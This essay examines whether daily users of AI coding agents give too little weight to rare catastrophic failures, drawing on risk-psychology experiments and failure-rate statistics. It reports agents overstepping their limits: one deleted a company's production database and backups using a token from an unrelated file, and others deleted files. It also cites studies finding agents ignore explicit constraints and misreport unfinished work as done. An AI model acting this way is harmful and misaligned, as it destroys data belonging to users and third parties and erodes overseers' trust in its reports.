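# Do Hands-On Users of AI Agents Underweight Rare Catastrophic Failures?

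## What does it mean to underweight a rare failure of an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. People who work with agents every day have to decide how closely to watch them. Psychologists have studied this kind of choice since the early 2000s, usually with small gambles. They have found that people who learn about a risk from their own repeated choices tend to act as if rare outcomes mattered less than their probability warrants, while people who read the odds tend to do the opposite. If the same is true of agents, users will become less cautious after many safe runs, even when a rare failure would be bad enough to justify staying careful. This is a hypothesis, and several steps in the reasoning could be wrong.

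On 24 April 2026, a coding agent caused the kind of failure at issue here when it deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try things out, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it also allowed volumes to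 be deleted. Railway's interface did not require confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the production database, which customers relied on, and the backups in the same volume.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to pick up their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup PocketOS could recover at that point was three months old, so Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

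Accounts of the case differ partly because some were written before the data was recovered. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that Railway had restored the data by Sunday. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that the company keeps a separate set of disaster backups offsite. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since given that interface the same 48-hour window. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to narrow a token's powers, while Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but that the process of creating one did not make the right choice obvious.

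Here, a catastrophic failure is an agent action that causes a very large loss, to the user or others, that is hard or impossible to reverse. For about two days PocketOS seemed to have suffered one, but the loss proved reversible because there were backups its founder had not known about. Similar reports have continued. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, described an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reported the loss of months of work.

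There is little evidence that safe sessions had made the founder in the PocketOS case careless. The company had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, and Crane told ABC News, in Leib's report, "I thought we were protected." Crane's post doesn't give the approval setting in use or the number of earlier uneventful sessions. The agent's "confession", a list of broken rules that it generated when Crane asked for a reason, doesn't explain much either. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, such text follows patterns in training data and in the conversation, without real understanding of consequences.

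### The choice at each prompt

Users of coding agents can choose how often they see permission prompts, which are requests to approve an action before the agent carries it out. In the Manual mode of Claude Code, a coding agent, these prompts appear before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. Users can also auto-approve, which means choosing a setting that lets the agent act without asking first. Cursor's documentation recommends its version, Run Everything, to users who "accept the risk and want zero prompts".

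Some auto-approve settings replace the user's review with an automated check. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that most subscribers would start in this mode from August. Its documentation warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises users to keep reviewing sensitive operations themselves.

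Whatever the setting, the user is trading a small certain cost against a small chance of a large loss. Write *c* for the cost of checking an action, *L* for the loss if the action turns out to be catastrophic, *p* for the probability that it is, and *q* for the probability that the user would notice in time. On average the check pays for itself when

*c* < *p* × *q* × *L*

As an invented example, suppose that checking a prompt properly takes 20 seconds, a catastrophic command would mean 300 hours of rebuilding, and a user who checks catches half of such commands. Checking is then worthwhile if *p* is above 1 in 27,000. A command that lists the files in a folder is probably far below that line. A command that deletes a storage volume, using a token from an unrelated file, is surely far above it. The value of *q* also varies. An attentive reader might well have stopped at the word "volumeDelete"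 in the PocketOS command, but many damaging commands look routine. The same calculation works for a separate backup or a narrower token, with the time or money it takes spread over all the sessions it covers.

### Reading the odds and living with them

Users rarely know *p*, and what they know instead depends on how they learned about the risk. Psychologists call a choice a decision from description when the person has been told the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and a decision from experience when the person has only the outcomes they have encountered. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the distinction with everyday cases. Weather forecasts and the leaflets in medicine packets support decisions from description, while someone deciding whether to back up a hard drive or when to cross a busy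 street has only past experience to go on.

Their main example was a disagreement between parents and doctors. A parent who looks up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. The doctor can read the same figure, but has also given the vaccine to many children and has probably never seen a seizure follow. If people give a rare event more weight when they read about it than when they have seen many cases without it, the parent and the doctor may disagree about the vaccine even though the same facts are available to both.

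An agent user is in a position more like the doctor's, but has even fewer statistics. A permission prompt shows a command but no failure rate. News reports of a deleted database describe the outcome but don't include how many sessions passed without such a deletion.

*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) describes a gamble much like the user's choice. One option is a sure loss of 3; the other is a 10% chance of losing 32 and otherwise nothing. Most people who read these terms take the sure loss, but most who learn them by trying the options take the gamble. The gamble loses 3.2 on average, slightly more than the sure loss. So a person who takes it chooses as if the chance of losing 32 were below 3/32, or about 9.4%. Psychologists call the number inferred from a choice in this way a decision weight, and underweighting means that this weight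 is lower than the true probability.

A single choice is weak evidence that someone underweights a rare loss, because a person who knows the odds perfectly but hates a certain loss would also take the gamble. The experiments therefore compare groups who face identical options but learn about them in different ways. The difference between the groups' choices is called the description–experience gap.

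### Three things that one word covers

Hertwig and Wulff stress that the weights are "as if" weights, measured against the true probability regardless of what the person has seen or believes. "Underweighting" can therefore cover quite different states of mind. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, distinguished sampling error, judgment error and probability weighting.

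Suppose that an agent with a given set of permissions destroys something important once in 5,000 sessions, and that a user has run 400. There is about a 92% chance that this user has never seen such a failure. If the user hasn't seen one, the failure rate in their sample is zero, while the true rate is 1 in 5,000. This difference is sampling error and involves no mistake in reasoning, since a perfect statistician with the same 400 sessions would have it too. Doctors face the same problem. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that if 2 in every 10,000 vaccinations against measles, mumps and rubella lead to a seizure, a doctor has to give 3,466 of them for an even chance of seeing a seizure.

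Judgment error arises when people turn what they have seen into a belief. It is the difference between the frequency they saw and the probability they would state if asked. Suppose a user has had two bad deletions in 400 sessions, blames both on an outdated model and now puts the risk at 1 in 10,000. That estimate is far below the observed rate of 1 in 200, though it may be right if the new model is that much better. Crane's "I thought we were protected" also sounds like a belief, though one about tokens and backups more than any frequency he had counted.

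Probability weighting is how strongly a person's probability estimate influences their choice. A user underweights a rare failure in this sense when they sincerely estimate its chance at 1 in 5,000 and know what the loss would be, but approve the command without reading it, as if the chance were 1 in 50,000. This is the narrowest sense of underweighting and the one most like an error in decision-making.

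The best remedy depends on which of the three is at work. A published failure rate could help a user whose own sessions have had no failures. But a user who already believes the rate and still skips the check would learn nothing new from it, so an automatic backup looks more promising there.

Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, found that people overestimated a rare event's probability when asked about it but underweighted the same event when they made choices. Szollosi, Liang and Konstantinidis (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, re-examined this finding and concluded that people's beliefs agree with their decisions but need not match the environment. The disagreement matters for studying agent users because, if Barron and Yechiam are right, a user who calls agents dangerous in a survey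 may still approve their commands without checking them.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put as an argument, the hypothesis runs as follows.

1. Serious failures are rare relative to the number of sessions that one user runs.
2. Users learn about the risk mainly from their own sessions.
3. People who learn about a risk in this way choose as if rare outcomes counted for less than their probability warrants.
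4. Each precaution costs something now.
5. So users' precautions fall below the level worth keeping.

Showing that failures are rare requires dividing the number of serious failures by the number of sessions, for agents with comparable permissions. Catalogues such as the AI Incident Database, where PocketOS is incident 1469, help count the failures but not the sessions. The rate also has to fall within a certain range for the argument to work, because a user who suffers a serious failure every month would regularly correct their estimate of the risk.

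The claim about where users learn is open to doubt. According to Leib, Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views within days, and many of its readers presumably use agents. Evidence for the claim would have to show that such news changes users' settings only slightly or briefly.

Premise 3 has the most experiments behind it, but they may not apply to catastrophic agent failures. Hertwig and colleagues counted any event with a probability of 0.20 or less as rare, and paid participants 2 cents a point, so the loss of 32 points amounted to 64 cents. A catastrophic agent failure may be thousands of times less likely and could ruin a company. To learn whether people treat such an event as they treat a lost 64 cents, we would need experiments with rarer and larger losses, or observation of people at work.

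The least controversial premise is that precautions have some downside, though its size is uncertain. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). But Anthropic sells the product, and the users who adopted auto mode may already have been more productive.

Finally, the conclusion that users take too few precautions assumes a standard for how much precaution is enough, and none of the premises supplies one. Underweighting reduces precautions, but whether they end up too low depends on where they started. Someone who starts using agents just after reading about PocketOS, and studies every prompt, even the ones for listing files, is probably checking too much. Losing some of that caution would be an improvement. Hertwig and Wulff note that overweighting can also do harm, since parents who give too much weight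 to a rare side effect may refuse a vaccine that protects their child. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that doesn't by itself show that they check too little, because most prompts, as Anthropic grants, are likely for safe, routine commands that a careful reader would approve too.

Users can have good reasons to check an agent less over time. The agent may have improved, or they may have learned which commands are harmless or started relying on backups or an automated reviewer instead. Leib reported that Crane told ABC News he was "still extremely bullish" on AI and would keep using it every day. That decision may be sound, because Railway's customers now have 48 hours to undo a deletion, so the loss from a repeat would be smaller. To show underweighting, a study would need at least a rough estimate of *p* and evidence that users take weaker precautions than that estimate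 justifies.

Even that shortfall could have another cause. In the sum above, *L* covers everyone's loss, and much of the loss in April fell on rental firms that had never chosen to use an agent. A user who weights every probability correctly but counts only the damage to their own business will also take too few precautions.

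## How much can a long run of safe sessions tell a user?

To judge whether a user underweights a risk, we need to know what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the same evidence. For most agent users, that evidence is a count of sessions without a catastrophic failure. The simplest way to interpret the count is to assume that every session has the same probability *p* of a catastrophic failure, that sessions don't affect one another, and that the user notices every failure. These assumptions are all doubtful for agents, but even under such generous assumptions, a user can learn rather little about *p* from several hundred safe sessions.

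### The chance of a clean record

One session passes safely with probability 1 − *p*. Two in a row do so with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and *n* in a row with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Someone who runs five sessions every working day reaches *n* = 750 in roughly seven months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how the habits of Claude Code users have changed by about that point. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the formula shows that about 47% of users will have seen no failure after 750 sessions. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, about 93% will have seen none.

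One of these agents is ten times as dangerous as the other, but 750 sessions without a catastrophic failure would be unremarkable with either. The chance of such a record is 93% with the safer agent and 47% with the more dangerous one, so it favours the safer agent by only about two to one. A user who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now put the chance that they have the safer agent at 66%. About 470 of every 1,000 people using the more dangerous agent could truthfully report such a record to their colleagues.

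### The rule of three

The same formula can be turned around to ask how high *p* could be before a clean record became surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5%, so the boundary lies where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

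According to the rule of three, after *n* clean runs the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for *p*, the probability of failure per run, is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for *n* above 30 to their fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death or even a complication.

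For 750 clean sessions, the upper bound on *p* is 1 in 250. If an agent failed at that rate, about one user in twenty would still see no failures in 750 sessions. The bound is not an estimate of *p*, which is probably a good deal lower.

### Whether to keep checking

Suppose that checking an agent's work takes 5 minutes a session and reliably prevents a failure that would lose the user 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. Checking then saves time on average if *p* is above 5/6,000, or 1 in 1,200. After 750 clean sessions, the upper bound is still almost five times that high, so the user can't rule out that checking saves time. Getting the bound down to 1 in 1,200 takes about 3,600 clean sessions, or nearly three years at five per workday.

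Checking for three years may still not be worth the time. The 3,600 checks would take 300 hours, three times the loss from the failure they guard against. If *p* were 1 in 10,000, they would save 36 hours on average. A user can apply the rule of three to find which failure rates are hard to reconcile with the record. But the decision to check depends on the expected loss, and a deliberately pessimistic failure rate is a poor basis for estimating that.

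*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that such bounds also become more pessimistic when people combine them. A user who puts separate bounds of 1 in 250 on deleted files, leaked passwords and misdirected emails might add them up to get 3 in 250. But the same 750 sessions were free of all three, so the bound on having any of them is still 1 in 250.

### What the user believed beforehand

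To find the expected loss, a user has to average over all the values that *p* might have, giving more weight to the plausible ones. Bayesian statistics does this by starting from a prior, a description of what the user believed before the first session, and updating it with the record. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, use a family of priors with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Holding such a prior is like having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* sessions. After *n* further clean sessions, the average value of *p* is

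*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Statisticians have more than one standard prior for a person who claims to know nothing about *p*. The uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, has *a* = *b* = 1. The Jeffreys prior has *a* = *b* = ½. Choosing one over the other reverses the decision here, although in many problems the choice hardly matters.

| Starting belief | Average *p* after 750 clean sessions | Expected loss from skipping one check | With a 5-minute check |
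|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 1 in 752 | 8.0 minutes | keep checking |
| Jeffreys prior | 1 in 1,502 | 4.0 minutes | stop |
| Like 1 failure in 200 sessions | 1 in 950 | 6.3 minutes | keep checking |
| Like 1 failure in 2,000 sessions | 1 in 2,750 | 2.2 minutes | stop |

Both know-nothing priors put half of the probability on values of *p* above one half. Neither describes a realistic user, because someone who believed that would not have started using the program. Winkler and colleagues argue that when an event has not yet happened, people should put what they know into the prior, because there is too little data to correct a poor one.

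Winkler's co-author Smith had a newborn daughter who was screened for rare metabolic disorders and was the first baby to test positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound for the false-positive rate, about 1 in 4,300, she had a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Using an average rate based on expert advice, 1 in 14,000, the chance was 5.3%. The bound is meant to be cautious, but here it made the danger look about a third as large as the average did. Winkler and colleagues conclude that people should use the average for a single decision like this one.

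For agent users, this means that two people with identical clean records can reasonably make different choices, one to keep checking and the other to stop. An observer can't call it underweighting when someone stops after 750 sessions without some idea of what that person had reason to believe at the start. Stopping then is still too early, though, for someone whose sincere prior was 1 in 200, as in the third row of the table.

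### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers faced a harder version of the problem when software began to fly aircraft. A common requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether testing could ever show that a program met this requirement.

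For an observer with no useful prior beliefs, they derived a simple result. If a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half. A clean period therefore buys an even chance of another clean period of the same length, and an even chance of a billion safe hours takes a billion safe hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. For the agent user with a uniform prior, 750 clean sessions likewise give an even chance that the next 750 will be clean. (With the Jeffreys prior it is about 71%.)

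Strong prior beliefs could make up for the missing evidence only by supplying most of the confidence themselves. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what an observer would have to believe to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their most favourable example, the observer already gave it a 46% chance before the test, so the 1,000 hours raised the estimate by only four percentage points.

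One person's experience can eventually help show whether failures are rarer than 1 in 1,200 sessions, but larger losses set thresholds too low to test this way. If a failure would destroy 10,000 hours of work, enough to put a small company out of business, a 5-minute check is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1 in 120,000. Bringing the rule-of-three bound down that far would take 360,000 clean sessions, or about 290 years at five per working day. A personal record is therefore least informative about failures of that size, however carefully the user keeps it. Littlewood and Strigini report that the British nuclear industry, facing the same difficulty, had guidelines that forbade anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed designers towards separate backup mechanisms.

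### Why agents make the problem worse

These calculations assume that every session carries the same risk, but with agents the risk keeps changing as providers replace the model, users grant wider permissions, and tasks get bigger. The amount of exposure in a session can change too. Anthropic reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. If the agent changed substantially 100 sessions ago, and the user can't say how far the older record still applies, it is safer to count only those last 100 sessions. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 33.

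The changes may well be improvements. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found that misalignment, defined as a breakdown that led the developer to object or correct the agent, became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026. But violations of the developer's explicit constraints made up a growing share of these breakdowns. Newer systems can also fail in unfamiliar ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured.

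A failure rate also depends as much on the situation as on the agent. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes replays of ten real destructive incidents with two commercial coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, both running unattended. Across nine of the replays, neither agent did any harm in 27 sessions. In the tenth, both deleted files every time, while matched control sessions lost nothing. Pooling the 27 harmless sessions would give an upper bound of about 10% on the rate of harm, which is not very reassuring, and that bound would not apply to the tenth case. A user could run 750 sessions without encountering a situation like the tenth, then lose files the first time one arises.

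Sessions on the same project also tend to resemble each other. Tang and colleagues found that 52% of sessions that followed one with some misalignment in the same code repository were also misaligned, compared with 34% of sessions that followed one without any. Most of those episodes were minor, and catastrophic failures may not cluster similarly. If they do, 750 sessions on the same project provide less evidence about the risk than 750 independent trials would.

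A user's record contains only the failures they noticed. If half go unnoticed, the upper bound on the failure rate after 750 apparently safe sessions doubles to 1 in 125. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files. In the reports where it was known whether users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The true share of hidden damage is presumably higher, since people seldom report what they haven't seen. Agents can also mislead users by misdescribing their work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* analyzed 8,600 transcripts and found severe "overselling", such as declaring an unfinished task done or concealing an ongoing error, in 1.8% of sessions.

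Finally, the worked example assumed that every failure loses the user the same amount of time. Suppose instead that 99 failures in 100 lose 6,000 minutes each and the hundredth loses a million. The average loss is then about 16,000 minutes, and a 5-minute check is worthwhile if the chance of failure is at least roughly 1 in 3,200. A person who had lived through 50 failures would still have about a 60% chance of never having had a million-minute one, and in that case would keep estimating the loss from a failure at 6,000 minutes. Real losses also vary in whether they can be recovered. Where the file-misuse reports made this clear, 40% of cases involved data that was partly or wholly gone for good.

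### Counting failures in other people's sessions

News reports can add other people's experience to a single user's short record, but they leave out uneventful sessions, and their sourcing can be thin. The story of the 48,000 deleted files, for example, rests on one developer's since-deleted Reddit post, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*.

Longer lists have the same gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 disclosed events, of which 92 were safety failures with no attacker involved, and 87 of those 92 led to real harm. People rarely publish harmless failures, so this doesn't mean that 95% of agent failures do harm. The authors stress that their counts reflect who publishes, and can't be used to estimate how often agents fail or which vendor's agents are riskier.

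Their data include an example of how such a list could mislead. Among the events in which a generative AI agent acted, real harm occurred in 54% of those with fully autonomous agents but only 8% of those where a person had to approve actions. Permission prompts may protect users, but this comparison is not evidence that they do. The approval group had only 25 records, and 23 of them were vulnerabilities that researchers had disclosed or demonstrated, which hardly ever involve a real victim. The other two came from actual attacks or accidents, and both did harm.

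Other collections can't show how often sessions fail, because they don't count sessions. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) confirmed 547 safety problems among 16,586 issues filed by users on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which is 3.3% of complaints rather than of sessions. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) examined 30 episodes, and its author cautions that they were picked for good documentation and show how control breaks down, not how often. Companies have data on far more sessions. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months without one alert at the highest severity. However, that level is designed for behavior such as scheming, and accidental damage to a database might not reach it.

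Tang and colleagues provide the closest thing to a usable public rate. They found 11 episodes of hard-to-reverse damage in 20,574 sessions, or about 1 in every 1,870. With only 11 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 1,050 to 1 in 3,750, a range that includes the 1-in-1,200 threshold from the worked example.

The other uncertainties are probably larger. The sessions came from developers who had made their logs public, and the method could detect only failures they complained about in the chat. An AI model graded the severity of each episode and agreed with human experts 64% of the time. It put another 1,361 episodes in the "easily reversed" category. If 1 in 124 of those were actually serious, the number of serious cases would double. But some of the 11, such as a downgrade of software packages, don't sound catastrophic, so the rate of true catastrophes could be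 well below 1 in 1,870.

Still, suppose a user took the figure at face value and did the same sort of work as those developers. Adding the user's own 750 clean sessions to the pool would change the estimate from 1 in 1,870 to 1 in 1,939. Seven months of use would have changed it by less than 4%, so the case for checking would be almost exactly as strong as on the first day.

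## What do experiments on choices learned from experience show?

Until the early 2000s, psychologists who studied risky choice almost always told people the odds. Hertwig and colleagues cite a review of experiments that covered 226 choices between a gamble and a sure amount worth the same on average. In every one, participants read the probabilities before choosing.

The best-known theory of these choices is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It says that people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which is higher than the probability when the outcome is rare. One of their questions asked people to choose between a sure loss of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The two are equal on average, but only 20% of people took the gamble, according to Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*.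 As Hertwig and Erev point out in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, the extra weight on small probabilities would explain why the same people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. It would also make someone who had only read about agent failures too careful. But the loss of 5,000 was hypothetical, and people answered the question only once.

### Two unmarked buttons

In a 2003 paper, *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*, Greg Barron and Ido Erev had participants choose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons on a screen. Participants learned what the buttons did only from the payoffs that followed each press. In one problem, they always lost 3 points when they pressed the safe button. When they pressed the risky button, they lost 32 points a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. Barron and Yechiam report that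 over 400 rounds, participants pressed the risky button 60% of the time. Someone who pressed it that often would have kept choosing it despite losing 32 points about 24 times.

A dislike of certain losses could also produce this result, but Barron and Erev's other problems count against that explanation. When participants chose between a sure loss of 9 points and a 90% chance of losing 10, the rare event was losing nothing, and they pressed the risky button only 37% of the time. When they chose between a sure gain of 3 points and a 10% chance of gaining 32, they pressed the risky button only 28% of the time. In each case they favoured the button that did better in most rounds.

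Unlike Kahneman and Tversky's participants, these participants learned from experience and made hundreds of choices instead of one. Hertwig and colleagues separated these two differences. They gave six problems to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa, with 25 students in each group for each problem. One group read the odds, while the other could press both buttons as often as they liked with no money at stake and then made a single choice for real money. The students who could press the buttons did so a median of only 15 times per problem, across both buttons.

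| Option with the rare event | Alternative | Rare event | Chose it after reading | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | win 3 for sure | winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | lose 3 for sure | losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | lose 3 for sure | losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
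| 10% chance of winning 32 | win 3 for sure | winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

More students accepted the option after sampling it than after reading about it when the rare event was unwelcome (the first two rows), and fewer did when it was welcome (the other four). The differences averaged 36 percentage points, and all but the one in the third row were statistically reliable. These students chose only once, so the effect doesn't require repeated choice.

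The second row most resembles a decision about whether to take a precaution. Among students who read the odds, 64% accepted a certain loss of 3 points, compared with 28% of those who sampled. Accepting that loss was the better choice on average, but only by a fraction of a cent.

Hertwig and colleagues also recorded each student's draws. Twelve of the 25 samplers drew the loss of 32 less often than its true rate, and all twelve took the gamble. Of the other thirteen, six took it and seven paid. The groups are tiny, but 7 out of 13 (54%) is not far from the 64% who paid after reading. Much of the gap in this problem seems to come from students whose draws made the risky button look safer than it was.

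An agent user with several hundred clean sessions is in much the same position as those twelve students. But a student who never drew the loss of 32 had no way of knowing it existed, while most people who use coding agents have at least heard that an agent can delete a database.

### When people can read the odds too

A later experiment combined the two kinds of information. In *From Anomalies to Forecasts* (2017), Erev, Ert and colleagues gave 125 students at two Israeli universities 30 problems, each for 25 rounds. The odds were on the screen throughout. The students saw no outcomes for the first five rounds of each problem. After each later choice, they saw what they had won or lost and what the other option would have given them. At the end they received the payoff from one round picked at random, so a gain in one round couldn't offset a loss in another.

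In one problem, the students chose between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. Before seeing any outcomes, they gambled 48% of the time. This rose to 63% in the next five rounds and stayed between 62% and 64% until the end. Erev describes this as a reversal of preference, but the starting point was close to an even split and may not have been a preference. A separate group of 60 students, who made the choice once with no feedback, gambled 42% of the time.

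The change was quick and lasting, but it amounted to about 15 choices in every 100. After twenty rounds of feedback, the students still chose the sure loss more than a third of the time, even though it did worse than the gamble in 95% of rounds. A taste for risk doesn't explain the shift, because they gambled less after feedback in the mirror-image problem, which had gains instead of losses. Choosing between a sure gain of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20, they gambled 39% of the time before feedback and 29% in the last five rounds.

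Erev and colleagues also checked whether repetition alone led people to give rare events less weight. During the five rounds without feedback, choices drifted slightly towards giving rare events more weight. Another 29 students, who saw outcomes from the first round, immediately drifted towards giving them less weight, and took the 1-in-20 gamble 71% of the time in their first five rounds. If this carries over to agents, users become less cautious because they see that nothing went wrong, not because they click through permission prompts all day. Even careful users get this feedback, because a check that finds nothing also shows that skipping it would have done no harm.

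In the problems above, the safe option and the gamble are worth nearly the same on average, so a small influence is enough to change the choice. Erev and colleagues also included problems where the averages were further apart. In one, the students could have a sure 19, or a gamble that paid 20 nine times in ten and otherwise lost 20. Choosing the sure 19 means giving up 1 point to avoid a 10% chance of ending up 40 points worse off. Three of their problems, restated this way, differ only in the risk avoided by giving up 1 point.

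| Risk avoided by giving up 1 point | Average loss avoided | Gambled before feedback | Gambled after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of being 40 points worse off | 4 points | 13% | 21% |
| 5% chance of being 20 points worse off | 1 point | 48% | 63% |
| 1% chance of being 57 points worse off | 0.57 points | 27% | 47% |

Feedback made people less cautious in all three problems. In the first row, where the safe option was better on average, people still chose it about four times in five. The last row comes from a different group of students, and there the safe option was worse on average. Before feedback, most of them chose it anyway, much as prospect theory predicts. Those who switched to the risky option after feedback came out ahead on average.

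The first row is mildly reassuring for agents, since reading a command that deletes a storage volume involves the same kind of trade-off. But the students could see the odds on the screen, unlike agent users.

### The size of the gap across studies

The largest collection of this evidence is a 2018 meta-analysis by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. It covers 80 data sets, with more than 6,000 participants and more than 70,000 choices. It includes only experiments like the one with the 100 students, in which people sample the options without consequence and then choose once.

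The gap was measured in two ways. The first was how often people chose as if they gave the rare event extra weight, which was 9.7 percentage points higher on average when they had read the odds than when they had sampled. The second was how often people's choices matched the predictions of prospect theory, which differed by 13.4 points between the two groups. The difference went in the same direction in most data sets, 21 of 33 on the first measure and 29 of 35 on the second. There were slight signs that journals had favoured positive results, but correcting for this didn't change the findings.

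Both averages are well below the 36 points of the 2004 experiment. Much of the difference comes from the kinds of problems included. The gap was about 20 points when one option was a sure thing, but when both were gambles it nearly disappeared on the first measure and was much smaller on the second. Only 28% of the choices in the analysis involved a sure thing.

Whether using an agent is more like choosing between a gamble and a sure thing or between two gambles depends on the precaution. A separate backup that works every time is close to a sure thing, because it replaces a possible disaster with a small, fixed loss. Reading each command before approving it is closer to a second gamble, because a user who catches half of the dangerous commands spends time checking and still faces the other half. The meta-analysis gives less reason to expect a large gap in that case. The near-zero figure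 should be treated with some caution, though, because problems with two gambles often contain two rare events and the first measure counts only the rarer one. Wulff and colleagues think the second measure may suit these problems better.

The gap was also larger for rarer events, but only when one of the options was a sure thing. It was somewhat smaller for problems that came later in a session. Paying participants based on their choices made no detectable difference.

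When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. These missed outcomes account for a large part of the gap, but a gap remained among people whose samples closely matched the true odds, and psychologists still disagree about why.

The meta-analysis left out experiments like Barron and Erev's, in which every press affects the payoff. For choices between a gamble and a sure thing, a preliminary comparison by Wulff and colleagues suggests that the gap is about as large in those experiments. Hertwig and Erev had reviewed results from three set-ups: free sampling, repeated choices where people see only their own payoffs, and repeated choices where they also see what they passed up. Rare events had too little influence in all three, and in the third, this was still true after a hundred rounds. In an experiment by Barron and Yechiam,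 24 students chose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 and a 15% chance of losing 20. The loss of 20 came up on the same 15 rounds for everyone, and the screen showed it even to students who had chosen the sure loss. They still gambled 74% of the time overall, and 80% in the second half.

Olschewski, Luckman and colleagues (2023), in *The Future of Decisions From Experience*, likewise conclude that people usually choose in similar ways whether they sample first or are paid for every press. The basic finding is among the most secure in this field, but its implications for far rarer and far larger losses are much less clear.

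### From 64 cents to a lost database

Hertwig and colleagues admitted that their 20% cut-off for rare events was somewhat arbitrary, and the rarest event they used had a probability of 1 in 40. The rarest loss in the table of what 1 point of safety buys had a probability of 1 in 100. That is still almost 19 times the rate of hard-to-reverse damage by coding agents, which was 1 in 1,870 sessions based on Tang and colleagues' figures.

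In choices that include a sure thing, the gap grows with rarity, but this pattern may not extend to catastrophic agent failures, which are so rare that most users have probably never met one. People in the repeated-choice experiments had met the bad outcome, often many times, and chose as if it mattered too little. Without that experience, agent users' choices depend a good deal on what they have read about failures and whether they remember it. The closest laboratory counterparts are the twelve students who had seen too few losses, all of whom gambled, and the 125 who could read the odds, whose choices shifted by 15 points. A user who has heard of disasters but doesn't know how common they are falls somewhere between these groups.

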